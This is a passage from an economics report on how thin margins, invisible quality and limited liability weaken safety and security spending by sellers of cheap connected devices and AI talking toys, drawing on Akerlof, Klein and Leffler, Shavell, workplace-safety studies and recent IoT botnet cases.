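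A cost that every seller bears can still shrink a market, as the rise in memory prices did for the cheapest phones. McFadden, Wood and colleagues (2019), in *The economics of the security of consumer-grade IoT products and services*, warn that strict security requirements could raise prices, put people off connected devices and encourage a black market in devices that don't comply. But most filters cost a much smaller share of a toy's price than memory does of a phone's.

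A seller can also recover a cost that its rivals don't pay if buyers notice and value the difference. A parent can feel softer plush in the shop and may pay extra for it. But parents can't see a filter, so a seller who adds one for 2 yuan either makes a profit of 2.5 yuan instead of 4.5 or charges 101 yuan for a toy that looks the same as a rival's at 99.

### When buyers can't tell

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof worked out what happens to quality in such a market. His example was second-hand cars, where the owner knows whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad one) and the buyer doesn't.

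In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars worth more than that withdraw them, and the average quality falls to 0.375, worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less than the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

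Toy sellers can choose the quality of what they sell, but a similar problem arises. Suppose a good filter costs 2 yuan to provide and parents would pay 10 yuan more for a toy that has one. If they can't tell which toys have one, they will pay extra only in proportion to the share of toys that do. When one of 100 equal-sized sellers adds a filter, that share rises by one percentage point, and parents will pay 0.1 yuan more for every toy on the market, including those of the other 99 sellers. The seller spends 2 yuan per toy to earn 0.1 yuan more, so it drops the filter. The others do the same, and parents go without a filter they would have paid for. Akerlof describes this as a market in which the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group and not to the one who supplied it.

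The example assumes that parents know how many toys have filters. If they wrongly assume that any toy on sale must be safe, the market won't shrink as Akerlof's does, and unsafe toys will keep selling at the same price as safe ones. A seller who has never tested the toy may not know whether it is safe either, but the incentive is the same, because a seller who can't charge for a filter has no reason to find out whether the toy needs one.

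McFadden and colleagues attribute weak security in connected devices to the same ignorance among buyers and to two other causes. The maker doesn't bear the losses from a break-in, and criminals can use a hacked device to attack strangers, whose losses concern neither the maker nor the owner. This last problem is smaller for a toy's conversations, because the person at risk is usually the buyer's own child. Parents therefore have good reason to pay for a safe toy if someone can show them which toys are safe.

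Akerlof lists four institutions that can help: guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. A guarantee works well for a toy that stops talking but badly for one that gives a child bad advice, because the parent has to notice the problem first. A chain of shops can check what it sells and has a reputation to protect, while a licence relies on an outside body to check. A brand name lets buyers punish a company by not buying from it again, but whether that threat is enough to stop the company from cutting safety depends on its margin.

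### What a seller stands to lose

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a seller would keep a promise about quality if no court or regulator enforced it. They assumed that buyers can't check quality before paying but immediately tell one another about a bad product, so a seller who cheats once loses all future customers.

The threat of losing future sales doesn't keep quality up if the price covers only the cost of an honest product, because those sales would earn the seller no profit, while cheating brings in extra money now. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality. To get anything better, they have to pay a premium on every purchase, large enough that the seller's future premiums are worth more than a one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money".

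Parents won't discover every missing filter, so a version for toys needs a chance of discovery. Suppose a seller earns a unit margin *m* after paying for safety and would save *s* per toy by cutting it. Each year there is a chance *q* that buyers find out and the seller loses the business. The discount rate *r* measures how much less the seller values a dollar next year than a dollar now. If sales stay the same from year to year, the business is worth this much per toy of yearly sales:

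with safety: m ÷ r

without safety: (m + s) ÷ (r + q)

The chance of discovery has the same effect as a higher discount rate, because it makes future income less likely. The seller does better to keep safety if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by *r* and by (*r* + *q*) gives *mr* + *mq* ≥ *mr* + *sr*, which simplifies to:

m ≥ r × s ÷ q

If cutting safety saves $1 and the discount rate is 0.5, a seller with a 10 percent chance of discovery needs a margin of at least $5 to stay honest. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, $1 is enough. If discovery is certain, as Klein and Leffler assume, 50 cents is enough.

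A discount rate of 0.5 is much higher than any bank's interest rate because it also includes the chance that the business ends for some other reason. A seller who pays 10 percent interest and has a little over one chance in four of closing within the year should discount the future at about 0.5. A large company that expects to last for decades might use 0.1 and would need only a fifth of the margin.

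The table applies the condition to the two toys from the start of the report, whose sellers keep 4.5 yuan and about 200 yuan before paying for any of these measures. It gives the lowest yearly chance of discovery at which the seller would do better to pay, assuming a discount rate of 0.5.

| Safety measure | Cost per toy | 99-yuan toy | 399-yuan toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with a probe | 0.3 yuan | 4% | 0.1% |
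| Children's filter that forwards more chats | 2 yuan | 40% | 0.5% |
| Human review for a year | 13 yuan | Never | 3.5% |

So a thin margin weakens the incentive to spend on safety, by a factor of about 50 or more between these toys. The incentive also depends on the price of the safety measure. Even the seller of the 99-yuan toy has reason to pay for the cheapest filter if leaving it out has a one in 25 chance of ruining the business.

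Nobody has measured that chance. If a consumer group tested 20 toys a year out of the 2,000 results that an Amazon search returned, each toy would have a 1 percent chance of being tested each year. At that rate, the cheap toy's seller would skip all three measures, and the other brand would pay for a filter but not for reviewers. The chance is probably higher for well-known toys, which testers are more likely to pick, and for failures that parents overhear. It is lower if a company can survive the scandal, as FoloToy did after losing access to OpenAI's models.

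The condition also helps explain why rich companies cut safety. Meta's margins are huge, but few users would leave Facebook because software had replaced some of its moderators. That puts *q* close to zero, so no margin would be large enough to make keeping those moderators profitable.

Klein and Leffler point out three situations in which reputation stops working, and sellers of cheap toys may be in all of them:

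- **Buyers can't identify the maker.** When many toys share the same stock model and voices, a parent who hears about a bad rabbit may avoid talking rabbits in general, so the careless seller bears only part of the damage.
- **The seller can start again under a new name.** Klein and Leffler assume that a disgraced firm can't do this, but the owner of a small online shop can. If reopening costs one month's sales, the seller of a 99-yuan toy loses about 0.2 yuan of margin per toy of yearly sales, which is too little to protect a 2-yuan filter even if discovery is certain.
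- **Everyone knows when the seller will stop.** A seller in its last season has no future sales to lose, so it will cheat at any margin. Buyers who expect this won't pay a premium in the last season, which leaves the seller with nothing to protect in the season before it, and so on back to the start. If buyers don't know the date, a premium can still work.

Toys also last longer than hamburgers, which Klein and Leffler use as an example. A family that buys one talking rabbit can't punish the seller by buying elsewhere the next week, so the threat of lost sales depends on reviews reaching other families. A monthly fee strengthens that threat because the family can cancel.

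A company can make its promise more believable by spending money that it would lose if buyers left. Klein and Leffler give the examples of an expensive sign with the firm's name on it and a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. In their account, advertising reassures buyers even if it contains no facts about the product, because only a company that expects years of good margins can afford it. A toymaker might spend the money on a character that children know from television. A stallholder who buys modules by the box has spent almost nothing that would be lost if buyers left.

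Price can be a clue too. A parent who knew the costs in the table would not believe a seller who promised a year of human review with a 99-yuan toy. But a high price can come from inefficient production, as Klein and Leffler note, or from a fashionable design, so it doesn't prove that the seller spent anything on safety.

### Sellers too small to pay for the harm

If a family can sue over harm caused by a device, the seller has a reason to prevent that harm even if customers can't check the device's safety filter before buying. The threat of a lawsuit fails when the seller can't afford to pay damages.

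Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. A firm with $30,000 that causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so it treats the larger accident exactly like a smaller one. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss. The best level of care for society minimises:

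x + p(x) × L

A firm that ignores risk beyond its average cost, and whose assets *y* are smaller than *L*, minimises this instead:

x + p(x) × y

The fewer assets a firm has, the less it gains from preventing accidents. Shavell proves that under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, a firm with very few assets takes no care. The incentive to take care is stronger under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm it causes.

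If the small in-house test, which costs $1,600, cuts the chance of a $1 million harm from 3 percent to 2 percent, it prevents $10,000 of harm on average and is clearly worth doing. A brand that has sold 5,000 of the 399-yuan toys has earned about $140,000. If that is all it owns, the test saves it an average of 1 percent of $140,000, or $1,400, under strict liability. That is less than the test costs, so the brand skips it. Under a negligence rule, if a court accepts the test as reasonable care, the brand avoids a 3 percent chance of losing everything, which is worth $4,200, so it runs the test. A brand that has sold 10,000 of the 99-yuan toys has earned $6,400. It skips the test under either rule, because the test would save it at most $192 on average.

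Low assets are a different problem from a thin margin. A large electronics company may earn very little on each device and still own enough to pay a big judgment. But a brand with a thin margin and few sales builds up little that it could lose in a lawsuit, and its owners can withdraw what it earns. A brand that closes after one holiday season may have no assets left by the time a family notices the harm and finds a lawyer.

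Such firms also have little reason to buy insurance. If the firm with $30,000 insures itself for $100,000, seven tenths of the premium covers losses it would never have had to pay. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance works well when insurers can observe how careful a firm is and set the premium to match. If they can't, a fully insured firm has no reason to take care and may be less careful than it was without insurance. An insurer could easily check whether a toy has a filter, but it would struggle to judge how well the filter handles a five-year-old's speech.

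The law can also require sellers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may shut out firms with few assets that ought to stay in business. For example, they would exclude a two-person toymaker with assets below the minimum, even if it was careful.

Another remedy in Shavell's earlier paper is to make a richer party share the liability, if that party can control what the small firm does. For AI toys, the obvious candidates are the model developer and the marketplace. OpenAI and Baidu have far more money than a stallholder and can cut off a toy's access to the model, so the threat of a lawsuit would give them a reason to check who their customers are.

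### Evidence from airlines, factories and mines

Researchers have studied the link between money and safety in older industries, where they can count accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) in the previous year. Using the earlier year's margin keeps a crash's own effect on profits out of the comparison. She also allowed for the length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign routes, flying in Alaska and the steady improvement in safety over time.

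An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. But the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years, so it doesn't simply reflect some airlines having managers who are good at both profits and safety.

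The link between margins and accidents seemed strongest for the smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin went with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect for the largest airlines. Accidents are too rare for this difference to be certain. It was clearer in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, though airlines may not report them all. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines can raise money more easily in a bad year. Under either explanation, small toy brands would be more like the small airlines.

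A study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, found that airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that an airline's results were above or below its profit target. This suggests that managers are most tempted to save on safety when a small saving would let them reach the target. If so, a seller that is close to breaking even is more likely to cut spending on safety than one that is clearly failing.

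Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used a much larger sample in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, with injury records from 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries rose by 5.6 percent the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for a day rose by 6.5 percent. Injuries were linked to earlier debt but not to later debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

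Debt can still go up for reasons that also make work more dangerous, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed companies' cash for outside reasons:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008, the credit crisis hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due.
- Between 2002 and 2009, swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies had for their other, non-oil workplaces.

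Injuries generally fell when companies' cash flow increased and rose when it decreased, especially at companies with more debt. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by an estimated 8 to 12 percent. The oil test covered only 150 workplaces owned by 19 oil companies, and Cohn and Wardlaw accept that each result has other possible explanations. Still, it would be a considerable coincidence if all three results pointed the same way for other reasons.

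Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety is easy to cut because it pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure. The same is true of monitoring a toy's conversations. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders pressed them to cut costs. By contrast, Filer and Golbe (2003) found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that this study had a small sample and counted violations, not injuries. A firm short of money might save in ways that inspectors don't notice.

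Product recalls are closer to the case of toys, since the customer is the one at risk. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of failing, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more serious. Companies with a lot of debt due at the start of the credit crisis also had more recalls. A recall happens only if someone finds the fault, so these figures would not include failures that a struggling company hid.

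The strongest objection to blaming thin margins alone for poor safety comes from mining. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) matched three decades of world prices for 16 metals with injuries at US mines. A 1 percent rise in price led to 0.15 percent more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13 percent more violations of safety rules, even though higher prices make mines more profitable. A single mine has little influence on the world price of its metal, so a price rise makes it more profitable regardless of how it is run.

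This happens because safety also takes time. When metal prices are high, an hour of training or a slower pace of work costs the mine more in lost output. Charles and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of having more money by studying companies that own several mines. When the price rose for a metal produced by another mine in the same company, the first mine could receive some of the extra cash but gained nothing extra by digging faster, and its injuries fell.

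Extra money could make it easier for a toy brand to pay for testers, but the brand may still skip red-teaming in its best season, when a delay costs the most. A better margin is more likely to help with filters, which cause no such delay once they are running.

These studies support a modest link between weak finances and worse safety. The effects are mostly between 5 and 12 percent for a large change in a company's finances, far from the total loss of safety in Akerlof's market. But government inspectors visit airlines, factories and mines, whose accidents are hard to hide. A thin margin could have a larger effect on a toy whose failures only one family hears. The studies also compare companies with more and less money, while the sellers of the cheapest toys may never have paid for a filter they could cut.

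### What buyers pay for security they can see

A label on the box could show buyers how safe a device is before they pay for it. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Three Paper Thursday* describes a 2019 study in which Emami-Naeini and colleagues ran a survey and interviewed 26 people who had bought at least one connected device, such as a camera or smart speaker. Almost all the interviewees said they would pay 10 to 30 percent more for better privacy and security, but only if they were assured that the device provided it. The researchers then designed a detailed security label that people found easy to understand.

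On a 99-yuan toy, that would be an extra 10 to 30 yuan. The seller would keep 9 to 27 yuan of that after marketplace fees, two to six times the current margin per toy. This would pay for any of the filters above and, near the top of that range, for a year of human review.

People often say they will pay for something and then don't buy it, and nobody in these interviews had to spend any money. Their answers show signs of this gap. They ranked privacy and security behind features and price, which suggests that security made little difference to what they bought. When asked about concerns after the purchase, about half mentioned privacy or security without prompting, but by then the seller had been paid.

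Even if buyers paid only a tenth of the extra amount they said they would, the seller would keep 0.9 to 2.7 yuan more per toy. That would easily cover a filter that costs 0.3 yuan and might cover one that costs 2 yuan, but it wouldn't pay for reviewers. A shop could find out how much extra buyers would actually pay by selling the same toy with and without a label at several prices and counting the sales.

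The label also costs money, because someone has to test the toy. A $60,000 round of testing comes to about 42 yuan per toy for a brand that sells 10,000, which is more than any interviewee would add to the price of a 99-yuan toy. For a brand that sells 100,000, it comes to about 4 yuan. A label that anyone could print without a test would cost less, but careless sellers would print it too, and buyers again couldn't tell them from careful ones, as in Akerlof's market. McFadden and colleagues recommend that the industry create a trust mark and that governments prosecute companies for misleading claims about security.

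The interviewees also said they would trust a well-known brand without a label more than an unfamiliar brand with one. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument, since a famous company has more to lose. But a label would then do little to help a careful new toymaker, and a well-known brand could sell its toys without one.

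## What happened to security in cheap connected devices

Makers of cheap cameras, routers and television boxes had to decide how much to spend on security long before talking toys went on sale. Like a toy's filter, security is invisible in the shop, and makers pay for much of it after the sale.

### A cost that outlasts the sale

People keep finding flaws in the built-in software, or firmware, of every connected device for as long as it is in use. For each flaw, the maker has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and send it to the devices. In *Spend on Safety Measures & Call Out Insecure Practices for Safer IoT*, Marshall (2023), a security strategist at the networking company Cisco, points out that spending on security never stops, because a company has to repeat its security checks for every patch and new feature.

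The cost for each device is:

patching cost per device = yearly cost of patching × years of support ÷ devices sold

Take a $30 camera that leaves its maker a unit margin of $3 before any patching. Suppose the maker releases four updates a year, which cost $10,000 each to test and deliver, and fixes 20 flaws a year at $1,000 each. All these figures are assumptions. Patching then costs $60,000 a year, which comes to the following amounts per camera:

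| Cameras sold | 2 years of support | 5 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $12.00 | $30.00 | $48.00 |
| 100,000 | $1.20 | $3.00 | $4.80 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.12 | $0.30 | $0.48 |

Five years of patches cost a maker that sells 100,000 cameras its whole margin, but cost one that sells a million only a tenth of its margin. A maker that sells a camera model for three years and supports each unit for five has to keep patching that model for eight years.

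The maker receives all the income in the first three of those years. After that, it saves $60,000 for every year it stops early and risks only its reputation with buyers of its next product.

Patches also don't protect owners who don't install them. Light Blue Touchpaper cites a survey of 2,000 people by the software company Canonical, in which 40 percent had never updated their connected devices. If 40 percent of these cameras never get the updates, the maker pays $5 instead of $3 for each camera it protects. Automatic updates solve this, but the maker has to build them in before the first sale.

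### Mirai and its factory passwords

In 2016, malware called Mirai spread by searching the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers and trying a short list of factory user names and passwords on each. McFadden and colleagues explain that this worked because most home devices with a login came with the same easily guessed one, which owners seldom changed. The infected devices formed a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that an attacker controls remotely.

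That October, attackers used the botnet against Dyn, a company that directed web browsers to the right addresses. The devices flooded Dyn with traffic until it could no longer answer real requests, a method called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Bieler's *Market Dynamics Encourage Weak Security in Consumer IoT* puts the number of hijacked devices in the tens of thousands. Dozens of sites, including Amazon, Spotify and Twitter, were offline for a day, and about 8 percent of Dyn's customers reportedly left afterwards.

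McFadden and colleagues note that giving each device its own password adds to production costs, but don't estimate by how much. If it costs 5 cents to generate a password and print it on the label, that is less than 2 percent of the $3 margin on the camera. A maker can also have owners choose a password during set-up, which only requires software that engineers write once. So a thin margin is a poor explanation for the weakness that Mirai exploited. Makers more likely didn't bother to fix it because buyers never asked them to and the attack hurt other people.

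The same weakness was much harder to fix after the sale. Many of the devices Mirai took over had no way to receive updates, so a maker could have protected them only by recalling or replacing them. Replacing a $30 camera costs far more than the $3 the maker earned on it.

### The television box botnets

Most of the devices in the large botnets of 2025 and 2026 are TV streaming boxes. The botnets' operators make money from these boxes in two main ways. An infected box can play advertisements in a hidden window, which cheats the advertisers. It can also serve as a residential proxy, which strangers pay to use so that their internet traffic appears to come from the owner's home.

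XLab's *Long Live The Vo1d Botnet* reports a network of 1.6 million infected Android televisions in early 2025. That March, Google and several security companies partly disrupted another network, BADBOX 2.0. CE Pro's *Android TV Devices Again Subject of Large Botnet Operation* (2025) reports that BADBOX 2.0 had taken over more than a million cheap off-brand TV boxes, tablets, projectors and car entertainment systems. Google later raised its count to more than 10 million devices by April 2025, according to CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026).

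The BADBOX 2.0 malware reached devices in three ways, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025). Some left the factory with it, others downloaded it when first switched on, and the rest got it from apps their owners installed from unofficial app stores. Only owners in the last group could have avoided it by being careful.

A botnet called Kimwolf spread to more than 2 million devices by January 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) describes research by the start-up Synthient, which found that two thirds of the infected devices were Android TV boxes with no built-in security or login. Kimwolf's operators sent commands through residential proxies to other devices in the same homes, which routers normally shield from outsiders. Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies* reports that at least 67 percent of the infected devices had a debugging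 service switched on by default with no password. Engineers use this service to install and test software during development, and a maker can switch it off at no cost before shipping. If it is left on without a password, anyone who can reach it can install software on the device.

One supplier's fix did more against Kimwolf than most owners could have. Synthient warned the largest proxy providers on 17 December 2025, and ten days later the Chinese provider IPIDEA blocked access to home networks through its service. Dozens of providers eventually did the same, which broke Kimwolf into much smaller pieces. But blocking that access didn't remove the malware that, according to SecurityWeek, many of the boxes already had before anyone bought them.

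The maker itself was responsible for another botnet, which Google made public in November 2026. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, deliberately built a backdoor, a hidden way to control a device, into its TV boxes. Videostrong used it to enrol more than 1.3 million boxes in a botnet and sold access to criminals. These criminals had also spread their malware by other routes, so Google expects that shutting down their servers will cut off another 10 million infected devices.

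Google tests Android devices before it certifies them, but Videostrong's TV boxes loaded the malicious code only after their first start, so the tests missed it. Owners can't simply delete the code, because it reinstalls itself when the box restarts, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). Google has since changed its tests and banned Videostrong from making certified devices.

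A known brand didn't protect buyers either. Synthient found Videostrong's malware in boxes that Skyworth, a publicly listed company, sold under the name MECOOL (Krebs, 2026, *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*). The boxes had become popular after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed them in 2023.

In November 2026, researchers also reported that BADBOX had returned, according to *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests every day* (Udinmwen, 2026). CyberSec24 reports that the new version, BADBOX 3.0, produced about 40 billion fake ad requests a day at its peak. The totals for these botnets can't be added together because one box can belong to several of them. Google found up to three proxy programs on a single device.

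Videostrong earned money by infecting its own boxes, so a lack of money for patches can't explain its backdoor. Assuming three proxy companies each paid 10 cents a month for access to a box, the maker would earn $3.60 a year from it, more than the whole margin on the $30 camera. A thin margin may make such offers more tempting, but Google's findings don't include Videostrong's profits. Roku also earns most of its money after the sale, but does so openly.

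Owners often don't care what their TV box does to other people. On a mailing list run by NANOG (2026), an association of network operators, Benjamin Hatton, who works for a small internet provider, described customers who call about a slow connection. When his staff explain that the TV box is moving terabytes of data a day, some reply "but I bought it from Walmart/Amazon" and keep using it because the television is free, even though the box is slowing down their own internet. This is one provider's experience.

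### What the 2019 reports argued and what they measured

McFadden and colleagues and Bieler both argued in 2019 that connected devices have weak security for economic reasons: buyers can't judge security and makers don't pay for the harm, so makers compete on price, features and speed instead. The consultancy Plum wrote the McFadden report for the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, and Bieler wrote his essay as a student fellow at New York University's law school.

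McFadden and colleagues cite good evidence that devices were insecure. In a 2015 Hewlett Packard study of ten common types of device, 70 percent had serious vulnerabilities. In a 2017 study of 20 devices, every one fell short in at least one of four areas. The security company Symantec recorded a 600 percent rise in attacks on connected devices between 2016 and 2017.

None of these figures shows that thin margins were the cause, because they don't compare cheap devices with expensive ones or profitable makers with struggling ones. McFadden and colleagues argue that many devices are inexpensive and "essentially disposable", so profits "may be tight" and security may not be worth the money. This is reasonable, but they give no company's margin to support it. They also note that many makers had never developed software before and that security testing delays a product's launch. Either could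 lead to insecure devices even at a company with plenty of money.

Bieler notes that consumers say in surveys they would pay more for security, while manufacturers say in surveys that consumers won't. He suggests that both could be right if people pay for security in expensive devices but not in cheap ones with slim margins. In that case, makers of cheap devices would have less money for security and less reason to spend it. Bieler collected no data of his own, and he offers this only as a possibility and calls for more research.

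### Whether a higher price buys better security

Five years later, Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), in *IoT Market Dynamics*, tested the link between price and security directly. They obtained ratings from Consumentenbond, a Dutch consumer association whose laboratories test devices and give each a security and privacy score from 1 to 10. The tests cover several areas, including weak passwords, known vulnerabilities, updates and data sharing. They matched 385 cameras, printers, speakers and smartwatches with their prices and sales at a large Dutch online shop.

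They then compared the devices' ranking by price with their ranking by score. A correlation of 1 would mean that a more expensive device always scored better, −1 that it always scored worse, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated.

| Device | Price and security | Price and overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Printers | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Speakers | −0.49 | 0.76 |
| Smartwatches | 0.43 | 0.56 |
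| All together | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Across all devices, the link between price and security was too weak to distinguish from chance. Expensive devices scored clearly higher on an overall rating that also covers qualities such as ease of use and sound. This suggests that their makers spend the extra money mostly on things buyers notice. If so, higher margins would do little for security unless buyers could also see how secure a device is.

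More expensive cameras and smartwatches tended to be more secure, which gives the thin-margin explanation some support. But price rank accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in security rank among cameras and 18 percent among watches. More expensive speakers tended to be less secure. The four best-selling speakers, which made up 56 percent of speaker sales, cost more than average and had below-average security, and Vetrivel and colleagues warn that these four may have distorted the result. Speakers scored badly mainly because of their phone apps.

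The study provides little evidence about the very cheapest devices. Consumentenbond picks popular products to test, and these cost slightly more than the ones it leaves out. It would probably never test an unknown brand's TV box with an open debugging service. Security may therefore be much worse among the cheapest devices, even though price makes little difference among well-known products.

The sales figures also go against Bieler's suggestion. After adjusting for price, overall quality and customer reviews, Vetrivel and colleagues found that devices with a security score 1.5 points higher sold 56 percent more. The cheaper the device, the stronger the link. *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* also found, in an experiment with 180 people, that buyers were willing to pay more for better practices. But the Dutch sales figures don't prove that security attracted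 the buyers, who couldn't see the scores on the product pages. Makers that take care over security may also be better at marketing. Without the adjustments for price, quality and reviews, security scores and sales were almost uncorrelated.

A higher price doesn't always make a device more secure. In *Hacking Connected Home Alarm Systems* (2018), the Belgian security company NVISO tested one cheap and one expensive home alarm and found critical flaws in both, including some that could let an attacker switch off the alarm remotely. The cheap alarm could receive updates, but NVISO couldn't reach its maker. The expensive alarm couldn't be updated, and its maker ignored NVISO's first messages in August 2017. When NVISO got through in March 2018, the maker said it wasn't interested because it had just released a new model. NVISO cautions that two alarms are too few to settle whether price matters.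 But the second maker's answer is what one would expect from the camera example, since repairing an old model brings in no new sales.

Krebs (2025) reports in *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* that the Superbox, a TV box that costs about $400, also relays other people's internet traffic. Its price is a poor guide to its maker's margin, because buyers pay once for access to more than 2,200 channels and streaming services that normally charge every month. But like a cheap camera, the box brings in no subscription income after the sale.

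### How long makers keep patching

Since 2020, sellers in the Netherlands have agreed to tell buyers how long a smart device will get updates. In 2023, Vetrivel and colleagues compared 417 listings that appeared on both Amazon's Dutch site and another large shop. Only 18 (4.3 percent) gave complete information in both places, and the shops gave different support periods for all 18. Amazon usually listed an end date of April 2030, and for one product 1 January 2099, while the other shop usually promised 24 months from the product's introduction.

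If a maker promises updates for 24 months from a camera's introduction, someone who buys the camera 18 months after it comes out has only six months of promised updates left. For the maker of 100,000 cameras at $30, ending support after two years instead of five saves $1.80 per camera, which is 60 percent of the margin. Buyers do care how long updates last when someone tells them. In *Security Update Labels* (2019), people disliked a lack of updates more than any other feature they were asked to weigh.

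The few devices with complete information at both shops also had better update ratings, so a missing date may be a sign of worse updates. But neither shop's dates are reliable enough to show whether cheap devices get shorter support than expensive ones.

Light Blue Touchpaper describes a study by Nakajima and colleagues of how six larger brands, including Netgear and D-Link, patched 450 devices sold in Japan and the United States between 2006 and 2017. Five of the six released patches promptly, but the companies didn't fix severe flaws first, and they got no faster in twelve years. They also sometimes ended support for a device in one region while continuing it in another. Offering an existing patch in a second country should cost much less than writing it did. The study didn't include makers of the cheapest devices, which may well be slower.

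Some makers have even removed protections that cost almost nothing. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* (2019) reports that the Cyber Independent Testing Lab, an American testing group, examined device firmware from a 15-year period for signs of careful programming. These signs included address space layout randomisation, which puts parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker can't easily find them, and stack guards, which stop a program when an attack has overwritten part of its memory. Engineers can usually switch both on with a setting when they build the software.

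No company in the study showed steady improvement, and on average updates were more likely to remove security protections than to add them. These companies were already paying for updates, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why the updates made security worse, and it seems more likely that nobody checked how they affected security.

The lab also found many identical pieces of software in different companies' devices, which suggests that the companies share suppliers or tools. A supplier could fix a flaw once for all of them, much as Baidu could improve one filter for every toy that uses its model. However, each brand would still have to test the fix on its own device and send it out.

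### More flaws to fix in 2026

As of 2026, AI has greatly increased the number of flaws people find in software, because a model can search far more code than a human researcher can. This helps careful makers find their own mistakes before the first sale, but it also raises the cost of supporting devices people already own.

If the number of flaws in the $30 camera doubles, the cost of patching rises by only a third, from $60,000 to $80,000 a year, because the maker can put several fixes into one update and test them together. The bigger danger is that attackers may also find the flaws sooner, so the maker can't wait three months between updates. With monthly updates and twice as many flaws, patching would cost $160,000 a year. Over five years, a maker that sells 100,000 cameras would spend $8 per camera on patching, against a margin of $3.

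AI can also write fixes and run many of the tests. If it halves the cost of both, monthly updates would cost $4 per camera, which is still more than the margin. A maker that sells a million cameras would pay 40 cents per camera. More flaws therefore raise the cost per camera most for small makers, whose cheapest response is to end support early.

Once a maker stops patching a device, any flaws found later stay unfixed, so a camera from 2020 can become easier to attack each year even though the camera itself hasn't changed.

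### What carries over to AI devices

The history of botnets is probably too pessimistic a guide to what toymakers will spend on filters, because botnets mostly harm strangers, while a toy's bad answer harms the buyer's own child. That history applies more directly to the toy's own security. McFadden and colleagues mention several connected toys from 2018 that attackers could easily break into, gaining access to the microphone and the toy's location.

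Correcting a cloud model is also much easier than patching old firmware. If a toy explains how to light matches, the brand can change the model's instructions on the server, and every toy, whatever its age, will use the new ones from the next question. The change still needs testing, but parents don't have to install anything, which matters because 40 percent of the people in Canonical's survey had never updated a device. A toy that runs its own model loses this advantage and becomes more like the camera.

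Central control lasts only as long as someone pays for it. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, the electronics company Belkin announced in 2020 that it would shut down a cloud service that many of its cameras needed to work. An AI toy would likewise go silent if its brand closed. That would be a loss for the family, but safer than an old camera that keeps running without patches. The greater risk is that a brand dismisses the people who watch for problems but keeps its server running, so the toy goes on talking with nobody to correct it.

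Model developers also have more power over AI toys than Google had over Videostrong's boxes. Google could ban Videostrong from making new certified devices and seize its servers, but the backdoor remained in the boxes people already owned. When a model developer cuts off a toymaker, as OpenAI did with FoloToy, every toy that depends on that access loses its model at once.

Videostrong's boxes passed Google's tests in the laboratory and loaded the malicious code later. A toy brand could change its product after a test even more easily, because it can switch to a cheaper model or remove a filter on its server the next day without touching the toy. It might do this only to save money, not to deceive anyone. To know what children are hearing, a tester would have to buy toys in ordinary shops and repeat the test every few months.

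## How well the guardrails of AI toys hold at different prices

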